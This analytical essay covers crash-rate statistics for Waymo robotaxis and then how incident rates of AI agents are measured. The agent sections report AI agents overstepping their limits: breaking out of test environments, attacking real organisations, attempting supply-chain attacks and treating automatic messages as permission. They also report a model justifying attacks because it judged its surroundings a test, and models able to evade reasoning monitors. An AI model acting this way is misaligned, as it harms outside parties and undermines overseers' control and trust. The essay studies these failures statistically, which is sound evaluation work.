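Waymo's 64 crashes happened over 49.957 million miles. The 95% Poisson interval for 64 events is 49.3 to 81.7, which gives a rate of about 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles. The human rate is based on more than 900,000 crashes, so it has almost no chance error. The published ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.32, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
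|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| **All** | **64** | **50.0** | **1.28** | **4.06** | **−68%** |

Austin's figure is almost no evidence either way, because it rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. That count is consistent with a crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it, and with one crash fewer the table would show a 48% reduction. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

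Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco may partly reflect gaps in police records of human crashes. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes recorded there, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that police record fewer minor collisions in San Francisco. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, although Waymo had only five such crashes.

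The mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result. People drove 41% of their miles in Los Angeles, and Waymo drove 10% of its miles there. If people had driven Waymo's mileage in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Even the mileage of human drivers is uncertain. The official estimate fell by 18% in Phoenix from 2023 to 2024 and rose by 29% in San Francisco, though the number of crashes hardly changed in either city. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error. The reduction is still 67% with 2023 human rates for every city except Austin, which has only 2024 data, because the changes in Phoenix and San Francisco largely cancel out.

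### Waymo's figures and the insurance claims

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues wrote Waymo's own comparisons at 7.1 million and 56.7 million driverless miles, which both appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In 2024 Waymo published a third study, a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re that used liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Four of its six authors had also worked on Waymo's crash studies. Waymo's latest figures, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles to the end of June in the four IIHS cities and Atlanta.

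| Evidence | Driverless miles | Produced by | Reductions against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Waymo | 80% in injury crashes, 55% in police-reported crashes |
| Claims study, 2024 | 25.3 million | Swiss Re and Waymo | 88% in property damage claims, 92% in injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | 50 million | IIHS | 68% in police-reportable crashes, 81% in injury crashes |
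| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Waymo | 85% in crashes with serious injuries |
| Waymo's data, September 2026 | 271.3 million | Waymo | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in crashes with serious injury or death |

The studies cover many of the same miles, so their five results are not independent confirmations. The insurance claims add the most, because they don't require a judgment about what a driver would have told the police.

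Waymo's latest percentages imply that its cars had 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected under its human baseline. Waymo raised the police figures in that baseline to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Changing the baseline affects the number of crashes prevented much more than the percentage reduction. Without the correction, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%, while the number of crashes prevented would fall from Waymo's figure of 841 to about 510.

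The choice of area matters even more. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS baseline is 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly within the city. Waymo's latest rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its own baseline and 47% below the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's rate includes injuries that were never reported to police and the IIHS baseline does not.

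### Objections to the comparison

The human rate includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". Nobody can calculate the rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Suppose, for illustration, that they drive 90% of all miles. To match Waymo, they would need a crash rate of about 0.32 times the average, which means all other drivers would have to crash more than 20 times as often per mile as the attentive ones. Very drunk drivers might crash that often, but it's implausible for everybody who glances at a phone. Attentive drivers also get hit by other people, which limits how low their crash rate can go. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would therefore probably narrow the gap without closing it.

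For a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, taxi and ride-hailing drivers are often the most relevant comparison. Waymo says no public source gives both their mileage and their crashes across a wide range of outcomes.

Critics also suspect that robotaxis have easier roads. IIHS left freeways out of the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars weren't using them, but the remaining streets still differ. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' reportable crashes. Dense streets tend to produce more crashes per mile, which counts against Waymo, but low speeds help it by making each crash milder. Among all the federally reported crashes that IIHS examined, 18% of those on the slowest roads were reportable, compared with 44% of those where the limit was above 45 mph. IIHS couldn't adjust for these differences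 because it didn't have human mileage by speed limit.

The difference in driving hours probably biases the comparison in favour of human drivers, because Waymo's cars seem to drive more late at night, when driving is generally riskier. Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results may not hold in places that do.

Robotaxis are also newer than the average car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. By Waymo's figures, such braking halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of the total, so it would prevent roughly an eighth of all crashes. The Swiss Re study tested the objection more directly by comparing Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The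 reductions were 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims, each only two points smaller than against cars of all ages.

Empty cars are a bigger problem for the injury figures, because in 31 of the 64 crashes nobody was inside the Waymo to be hurt. Of the crashes with an occupied Waymo, 45% caused or may have caused an injury. If that share had applied to all 64, Waymo's rate of such crashes would have been 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%. That is a good answer, but neither adjustment is exact, because cars with passengers travel at different times and on different routes from empty ones.

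Waymo has a commercial interest in the results of its own studies because it sells the rides, and it also chose the outcomes and built the human baselines. However, it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, so others can redo the calculation. IIHS reached a similar conclusion with a different method, but it also relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that companies wrote. An independent audit of the mileage would help, although errors in the mileage could explain the whole IIHS result only if Waymo had overstated it more than threefold.

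A lower crash rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer injuries, because robotaxis may add traffic. If its injury crash rate were 82% lower than that of human drivers, a fleet could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before the total number of injury crashes increased. Robotaxi trips that replace a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have made, add some risk however good the driving is.

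### What the total conceals

The 68% reduction is an average of very different changes.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Single-vehicle crash | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.45 |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Another vehicle runs into the Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
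| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Driverless cars have the largest advantage over human drivers in crashes where the car's own driving matters most, and a much smaller one where another driver hits the car. The figure for cyclists comes from three crashes, so it is compatible with a large improvement even though it looks bad. Waymo's latest data show 9 injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected.

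In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied what kinds of crashes vehicles with automated driving systems (ADS) have, rather than how often they crash. This approach needs no mileage data, so it can include every operator. He used a language model to sort the descriptions of 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, then compared the driverless ones with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Because the federal files include so many minor contacts, he accepted a difference only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash.

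Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars, depending on the definition. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because Jang could check it against coded fields in the federal files. Those fields don't identify turns across a path, and the model's crash types matched them only 74% of the time overall.

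A smaller share is not the same as a lower rate. In the IIHS data, single-vehicle crashes are 6% of Waymo's total and 13% of people's, so the ratio of shares is 0.47. Multiplying by the overall rate ratio gives the ratio for this type:

**0.47 × 0.32 ≈ 0.15**

Jang's method would give the same result for Waymo as for an operator with the same mix of crashes but three times the human crash rate. That operator would have 41% more single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers (0.47 × 3 = 1.41).

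In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers as a whole the ratio is one to one, since every such crash has one car in each role. Robotaxis could also produce an uneven ratio by braking abruptly and causing more collisions from behind, but IIHS found that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars less often per mile than into human-driven ones, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

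Jang also found that the federal files can be misleading. When he counted any towed vehicle as a sign of a serious crash, reversing collisions seemed to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. The excess disappeared when he counted only tows of the other vehicle, because companies tow robotaxis that can't continue on their own, even after light damage. The wording of the reports also affects the results. Coded fields showed the driverless car hitting the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only 7 of them from the operators' accounts, so Jang used the coded fields for his main estimate.

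These totals leave out some dangerous behaviour. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Nobody was hit, so the crash rate didn't change. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers make this mistake too. A fair comparison would need to count how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter, and how many they pass illegally. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that company dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down rare failures and traffic jams.

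### What the record shows about deaths

At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, people would be expected to cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles:

**271.3 million × 1.09 / 100 million ≈ 3.0**

That rate includes rural roads and freeways. In the four cities, according to the IIHS data, 4,895 vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's mileage would be involved in about six fatal crashes. The two estimates measure different things, because a two-car collision that kills one person counts as two involvements but one death.

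Waymo had no fatal crashes in driverless operation during the IIHS study period. At the human rate, the expected number was about 1.1. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having none.

The larger dataset comes closer to an answer. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result. It counts about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. At most 3 crashes in this count can have been fatal, though it may miss crashes whose police reports Waymo hasn't yet obtained. The next table shows how likely so few fatal crashes would be if Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers and 6 were expected.

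| Fatal crashes in Waymo's data | Chance of that many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Zero or one fatality would be good evidence that driverless cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, but if there were two or three, the low count could still reasonably be due to luck.

Less severe crashes provide indirect evidence about fatal ones. Waymo's cars are involved in 82% fewer crashes with any injury per mile than human drivers on similar streets, and 95% fewer with serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from about 85% to 99%. Because the advantage grows with severity, Waymo's cars are probably also involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile, but the crash record hasn't yet demonstrated this.

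A single city has too few serious crashes to settle whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. In an earlier release, Waymo reported no crashes with serious injury or death in Atlanta, where it estimated that a typical driver would have had 1.2 over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars crashed at the human rate, there was a 30% chance of seeing none. Its website now shows a "100%" reduction in such crashes in Atlanta, Austin and Los Angeles. That figure is calculated correctly, but it is a poor prediction of future crashes.

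A fatal crash in the record also may not be the robotaxi's fault. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), police in Dallas said that a car hit a man in August and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's latest data end in June and exclude Dallas. A later release that included Dallas in August would probably have to count the crash, just as the figures for human drivers include those who did nothing wrong.

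### Tesla's comparisons

For years, Tesla has published how many miles its customers drive per crash with driver assistance switched on, next to a national average. Customers have to supervise the car, so the figure can't show how safe the car would be without supervision.

Comparisons have also used different definitions of a crash. Tesla's quarterly reports counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national average counted police-reported crashes. In Waymo's human baseline, an airbag deploys in the driver's own car about 1.06 times per million miles, while IIHS found 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Both rates describe human drivers, but comparing them directly would make the first group look almost four times as safe as the second.

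Many Tesla owners use driver assistance mainly on highways, whereas the national average covers all roads and many older cars. A better test would compare the same models on the same roads with the system on and off. Even then, drivers may switch the system off when conditions get difficult, so the miles driven with it on would be easier.

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, after the IIHS study period. Company employees rode in the cars, so those miles are not driverless. IIHS excluded Waymo's supervised crashes for the same reason. Tesla must report its robotaxi crashes under the federal order, but a crash rate can't be calculated from those reports without comparable figures for driverless mileage. If a robotaxi fleet in Austin had no reportable crashes, it would take about 0.9 million driverless miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one.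 If its rate were half the human rate, it would take about 7 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

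## Measuring incident rates in language models and agents

*AI agents* are language models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A series of incidents in 2026 showed how hard it is to calculate their failure rates.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts cases in which agents acted on real computer systems without permission. In July, agents that had broken out of an OpenAI cybersecurity test got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests, because a misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the internet. In August, Reuters relayed a report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, the Australian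 prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

One count is of organisations and others are of websites or separate actions, so adding the counts up or ranking companies by them would be meaningless.

The cases are also not all independent. OpenAI (2026) describes an incident at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for OpenAI. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The invented name of their target happened to match a real website, which one of the models then attacked. According to OpenAI, Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment, so one faulty setup can add an incident to several companies' records. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs the test included.

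### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published both the number of incidents it found and the number of runs in which they could have occurred. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

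Whether the 19 actions were incidents depends on the definition. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent incident as an event that directly or indirectly causes harm. That definition would exclude most or all of the actions, while one that includes near misses would count them.

Of the 122 runs, 10 included at least one unsanctioned action, a rate of 8.2% with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. Those runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions in total, but dividing 19 by 122 to get 15.6% doesn't give a failure rate, because a single run can contain several actions. If one agent had taken 150 unsanctioned actions in a single run and the others none, the same calculation would give 123%. The result can be reported as an average of 0.16 actions per run, but this doesn't show how many runs went wrong. It also depends on where the investigators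 decided that one action ended and the next began, and AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents".

The average over all 122 runs also hides large differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run, so nine of the ten runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
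|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| **All** | **122** | **10** | **8.2%** | **4.0–14.6%** |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, about 26 runs would have gone wrong at this rate instead of 10. The overall 8.2% therefore depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models as well as on how the models behaved.

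The intervals are too narrow because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. OpenAI says that in GPT-5.6 Sol's one bad run, the model used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public. If AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol alone, it might have found one fewer unsanctioned action, or none.

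The rate is also partly due to a mistake in the test's instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going out of bounds. AISI notes that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise. Separate rates for runs with and without the mistake would show how much it mattered.

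Ezell and colleagues call such conditions *contextual factors* and distinguish them from *system factors*, such as training, and *cognitive errors*, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell the three apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools. Public incident databases usually lack this information because much of it is sensitive.

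### One incident or 700

When many agents take part in one attack, an evaluator has to decide what to count. Suppose 1,200 agents that can message each other are taking a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and 700 of them join an attack on an outside company.

If the question is how often a test of this kind ends in a break-in, the attack counts as one incident, and the exposure is the number of comparable tests. If the developer had run 50 such tests, the rate would be 2%. Counting 700 incidents would make a single attack look like many separate failures.

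The rate of 700/1,200, or 58%, measures how readily an agent joins in once others have started. It is much less precise than the sample size suggests. If the agents decided independently, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But agents that exchange messages can influence one another. By the design-effect formula, even a correlation of 0.1 between them would reduce the 1,200 agents to the equivalent of about 10 independent ones, and raise the margin of error to about 31 points.

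An evaluator should publish both numbers and explain what each one measures. A database with one entry per event can't do this. The AI Incident Database's page *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists all 19 of AISI's actions as a single incident, which is reasonable for a catalogue of failures but gives that incident the same weight as an event involving one agent or 700.

### From a test with safeguards off to ordinary use

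AISI gave its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block dangerous activity. It did so to find out what the models could do at most, and it points out that the public can't buy them in this configuration. The 8.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents misbehave for customers. Getting from one to the other takes at least two more numbers:

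**deployment rate = share of tasks like the test × chance of unsanctioned action in such a task × chance that the safeguards fail to stop it**

If 1 task in 10,000 resembles AISI's exercise and the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the rate would be 0.0001 × 0.082 × 0.1, or about 0.8 per million tasks. If 1 task in 100 resembles the exercise and the safeguards stop half of attempts, the rate would be about 410 per million. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but the test result is compatible with either. The formula also leaves out misbehaviour in tasks unlike the test.

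A test of ability is even further from measuring an incident rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had told the models to do this, so the result doesn't show how often they would do it unasked. It is relevant to how severe incidents could be, because a more capable agent can do more damage if it goes out of bounds.

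### Comparing models on the same test

Such tests can't show how often incidents happen in deployment, so they are best used to compare models under the same conditions. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation that had gone wrong at AISI. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its target by tampering with software that the target uses. They gave each agent a difficult cybersecurity exercise, a record of failed attempts and what looked like an internet connection. Other language models simulated the computers and people the agent contacted, so nothing it did reached a real system. The cyber classifiers were again off.

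GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced fewer of the scenarios. Some runs ended before the agent got past an earlier obstacle, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

Both models were tested with the same scenarios, tools and grading. If the scenarios exaggerate misbehaviour by the same factor for both, GPT-6 Astra is still about 4.6 times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to act in this way. But for several reasons, the exaggeration might differ between the models, and neither percentage would carry over to real use.

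A language model wrote the 100 scenarios with guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour. For some follow-up tests, Souly and colleagues used the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early trials. It attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%) on those ten. Comparing that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% would be unfair, because GPT-6 Astra's own failures determined which scenarios were included.

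When Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the rate in the same ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. This more than sixfold drop was larger than the difference between the two models. The remaining 8% is worrying because the agent had clear instructions, but the drop shows that the rate depends on the instructions as well as the model.

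**Models that recognise tests.** GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified attacking on the grounds that they were simulated. It did this more often than the older models, so part of the increase may come from better detection of simulations rather than a greater willingness to cause harm. Souly and colleagues don't think this excuses the behaviour. The model also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of the flaws it claimed to have found in the simulation did not exist. In one case it miscounted the characters in a string and concluded the string was fake.

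**Changed tools and supervision.** In the ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A human supervisor could have refused, which might reduce GPT-6 Astra's rate more than the older models' rates, because the older models never asked. However, GPT-6 Astra also frequently attacked without asking.

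### A different test and the opposite ranking

OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. In realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions, destroying data or getting round controls. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that in an OpenAI simulation GPT-6 Astra had 34 flags in the more serious categories across 54,218 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. GPT-6 Astra's rate was about 6 per 10,000 tasks, with an interval of roughly 4 to 9. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same number of tasks, its rate was about 13 per 10,000.

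Both rankings can be right, because the tests cover different work. Which model causes fewer incidents overall depends on the mix of tasks. A rough illustration applies AISI's rates to tasks like its scenarios and OpenAI's rates to everything else, again assuming equal numbers of tasks. GPT-6 Astra would then have the lower overall rate only if fewer than about 1 task in 320 resembled AISI's scenarios. This calculation treats every flag and every attempted attack as equally bad and uses AISI's results without safeguards, so the true threshold could be quite different. But it shows that a rare type of task can determine which model has the lower overall rate when failures on it are hundreds of times more common.

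A company that wants to know its own risk should therefore test the models on a sample of its own tasks. OpenAI's simulation is probably the better guide for most office work, and AISI's for security work with open internet access.

Developers can also estimate rates from real use, as OpenAI did when it reported a 65% fall in undesired replies about self-harm. A relative change is useful, but for an absolute rate the developer would have to publish the number of tasks and the share of incidents that its monitoring detects. That share may be changing. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade them under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them, so it doesn't show that the model does this unprompted. Still, if monitors detect a smaller share of incidents,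 recorded incidents will fall even when behaviour hasn't improved.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of finding one. A service that handles a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 such answers daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, introduces a way to estimate such risks from small tests.

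Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that first gets a safe answer might get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. For a specific harmful answer, the researchers can calculate this probability from those the model assigns to each successive piece of text, so they can measure a chance of one in a million without generating a million answers.

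They then look at how the risk of the worst queries grows with the number of queries. *Extreme-value theory*, the mathematics of maximums such as record floods, shows that under fairly general conditions the far end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape. If *p* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, this assumption gives a straight line:

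**−ln(−ln p) = c + d × ln(n)**

The researchers fit *c* and *d* to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the line to larger values of *n*. If *p* is 10 to the power −*x*, every tenfold increase in queries along the line multiplies *x* by the same fraction, which is two thirds in this invented example.

| Number of queries | *x* | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
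| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The forecast suggests that at least one of a million queries would produce the harmful answer fairly readily, but a developer who saw only the first two rows might conclude that the model was safe.

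The danger doesn't have to come from one bad query. The chance that at least one of *n* answers is harmful is:

**1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this comes to 63%, although no single query is risky.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using between 100 and 1,000 of the queries and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of focusing on the riskiest ones.

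| Quantity forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | Factor of 6–7 | Factor of 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

These factors are converted from the paper's average errors, which are on a logarithmic scale. The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. In the paper, forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even errors of this size made little absolute difference. Underestimates are more dangerous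 than overestimates, and the extreme-value method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The method also worked reasonably well for misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, then asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how many of these sets would lead to the bad choice were typically wrong by a factor of 11. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it has real work and tools.

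All these checks used test queries from the same source as the queries being forecast. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the two sets of queries differ, which would happen if attackers learned from earlier failures or customers found new uses. They also extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires a factor of a million. Developers can use the method to tell that a rare behaviour is likely to appear, but its forecasts are too rough to serve as incident rates.

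Incident rates are harder to measure in agents because their harmful acts usually take many steps. A developer can't calculate the probability of a whole chain of actions from one answer, so it has to repeat the run. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, and five clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% in that scenario. Repeated runs are expensive: the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated network cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million.

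### Comparing agents with people

Souly and colleagues compared models only with other models, so we can't tell from their results whether a rate of 6.3% is worse than a person's. The closest human counterpart is a *penetration tester*, a specialist a company hires to attack its systems within agreed limits. A company would probably not tolerate testers who attacked outsiders in one job out of twelve, which is roughly AISI's overall rate. This is a reason to expect a much lower human rate, but it doesn't replace a measured baseline.

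Different kinds of agent failure need different human comparisons.

| Agent failure | Human comparison | Exposure | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting beyond its permission | Contractors who exceed their authorisation | Jobs of the same kind | Agents' logs reveal breaches that a client would never notice in a person |
| Misusing access to data | Insider misuse | Tasks that involve the data | Human figures may be per employee, not per task |
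| Breaking a live system | Outages that engineers cause | Changes to live systems | Agents may get the routine changes |

The unit matters as much here as it did for hospitals. As an invented example, suppose that one employee in 1,000 misuses data each year and that each employee completes 2,000 tasks a year, which comes to one incident in 2 million tasks. An agent that misuses data once in 500,000 tasks has four times the employees' rate per task. If it completes 100,000 tasks a year, it has 0.2 incidents a year, which is 200 times the figure for one employee. For a company moving a fixed amount of work from people to agents, the fourfold difference is the relevant one. If the agents' speed leads the company to do far more of this work, the total number of incidents will grow further.

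The logging problem resembles the one with driverless cars, whose minor scrapes are recorded while most human drivers' are not. An evaluator could avoid it by giving human penetration testers the same simulated exercise, with the same instructions, time limit and record of failed attempts, and logging everything they do. About 300 human runs in which no one went out of bounds would show that people do so less than 1% of the time. Even 50 such runs would be useful, since they would put the human rate below about 6%, far under GPT-6 Astra's 29.2%. However, the testers would know they were in a simulation and might take risks they would avoid with a real client.

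### The insurers' index of incidents and usage

Insurers need incident rates to set prices. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to use public data to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile for the most advanced AI. The group includes people from insurance companies, AI developers and universities, and its lead author works for a company that specialises in insuring AI.

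One study compared the growth of incidents with the growth of usage, without estimating an absolute incident rate. It built an index of each and set both to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's moderation figures, and Anthropic's. The usage index averages ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, with spending counted twice.

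By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

**3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196**

On these figures, incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years, while the number of incidents almost quadrupled.

Trout and colleagues tested whether the fall depended on any one source. When they left out one series at a time, the final ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. When they left out every possible combination of one or two series, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception used only the two companies' moderation figures, which are incomplete for 2023.

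Such tests can't detect an error that most of the series share. If the chance that an incident gets reported fell from 10% to 2%, the ratio would drop by 80% with no improvement in safety. Reporting may not have fallen far enough to explain the whole result, but Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that growing under-reporting heavily outweighs growing media attention in the AI Incident Database, which would make the fall in the ratio look bigger than it was. Other errors work in the opposite direction. For example, moderation figures include harms that companies prevented, and they rise when a company invests in detection.

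Another weakness is that the rates mix different kinds of events, such as banned accounts, lawsuits and news stories about chatbot mistakes, and different measures of exposure, such as monthly users and dollars of spending. Models that reason at length process far more text per task, which raises measured usage without creating more opportunities for harm.

The only comparison that uses one company's data for both violations and usage shows a much smaller change. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio fell by about 12%, while the full index fell by an average of 56% a year. The true improvement at OpenAI could be larger if it got better at detecting violations, but the gap is a good reason not to quote the 80% fall as a measured gain in safety.

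Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional, not definitive, and acknowledge that three yearly points are too few to establish a trend. The index is reasonable evidence that publicly recorded incidents grew more slowly than use, but it is weak evidence about agents because consumer chatbots dominate the usage figures and companies have reasons not to publicize their own failures.

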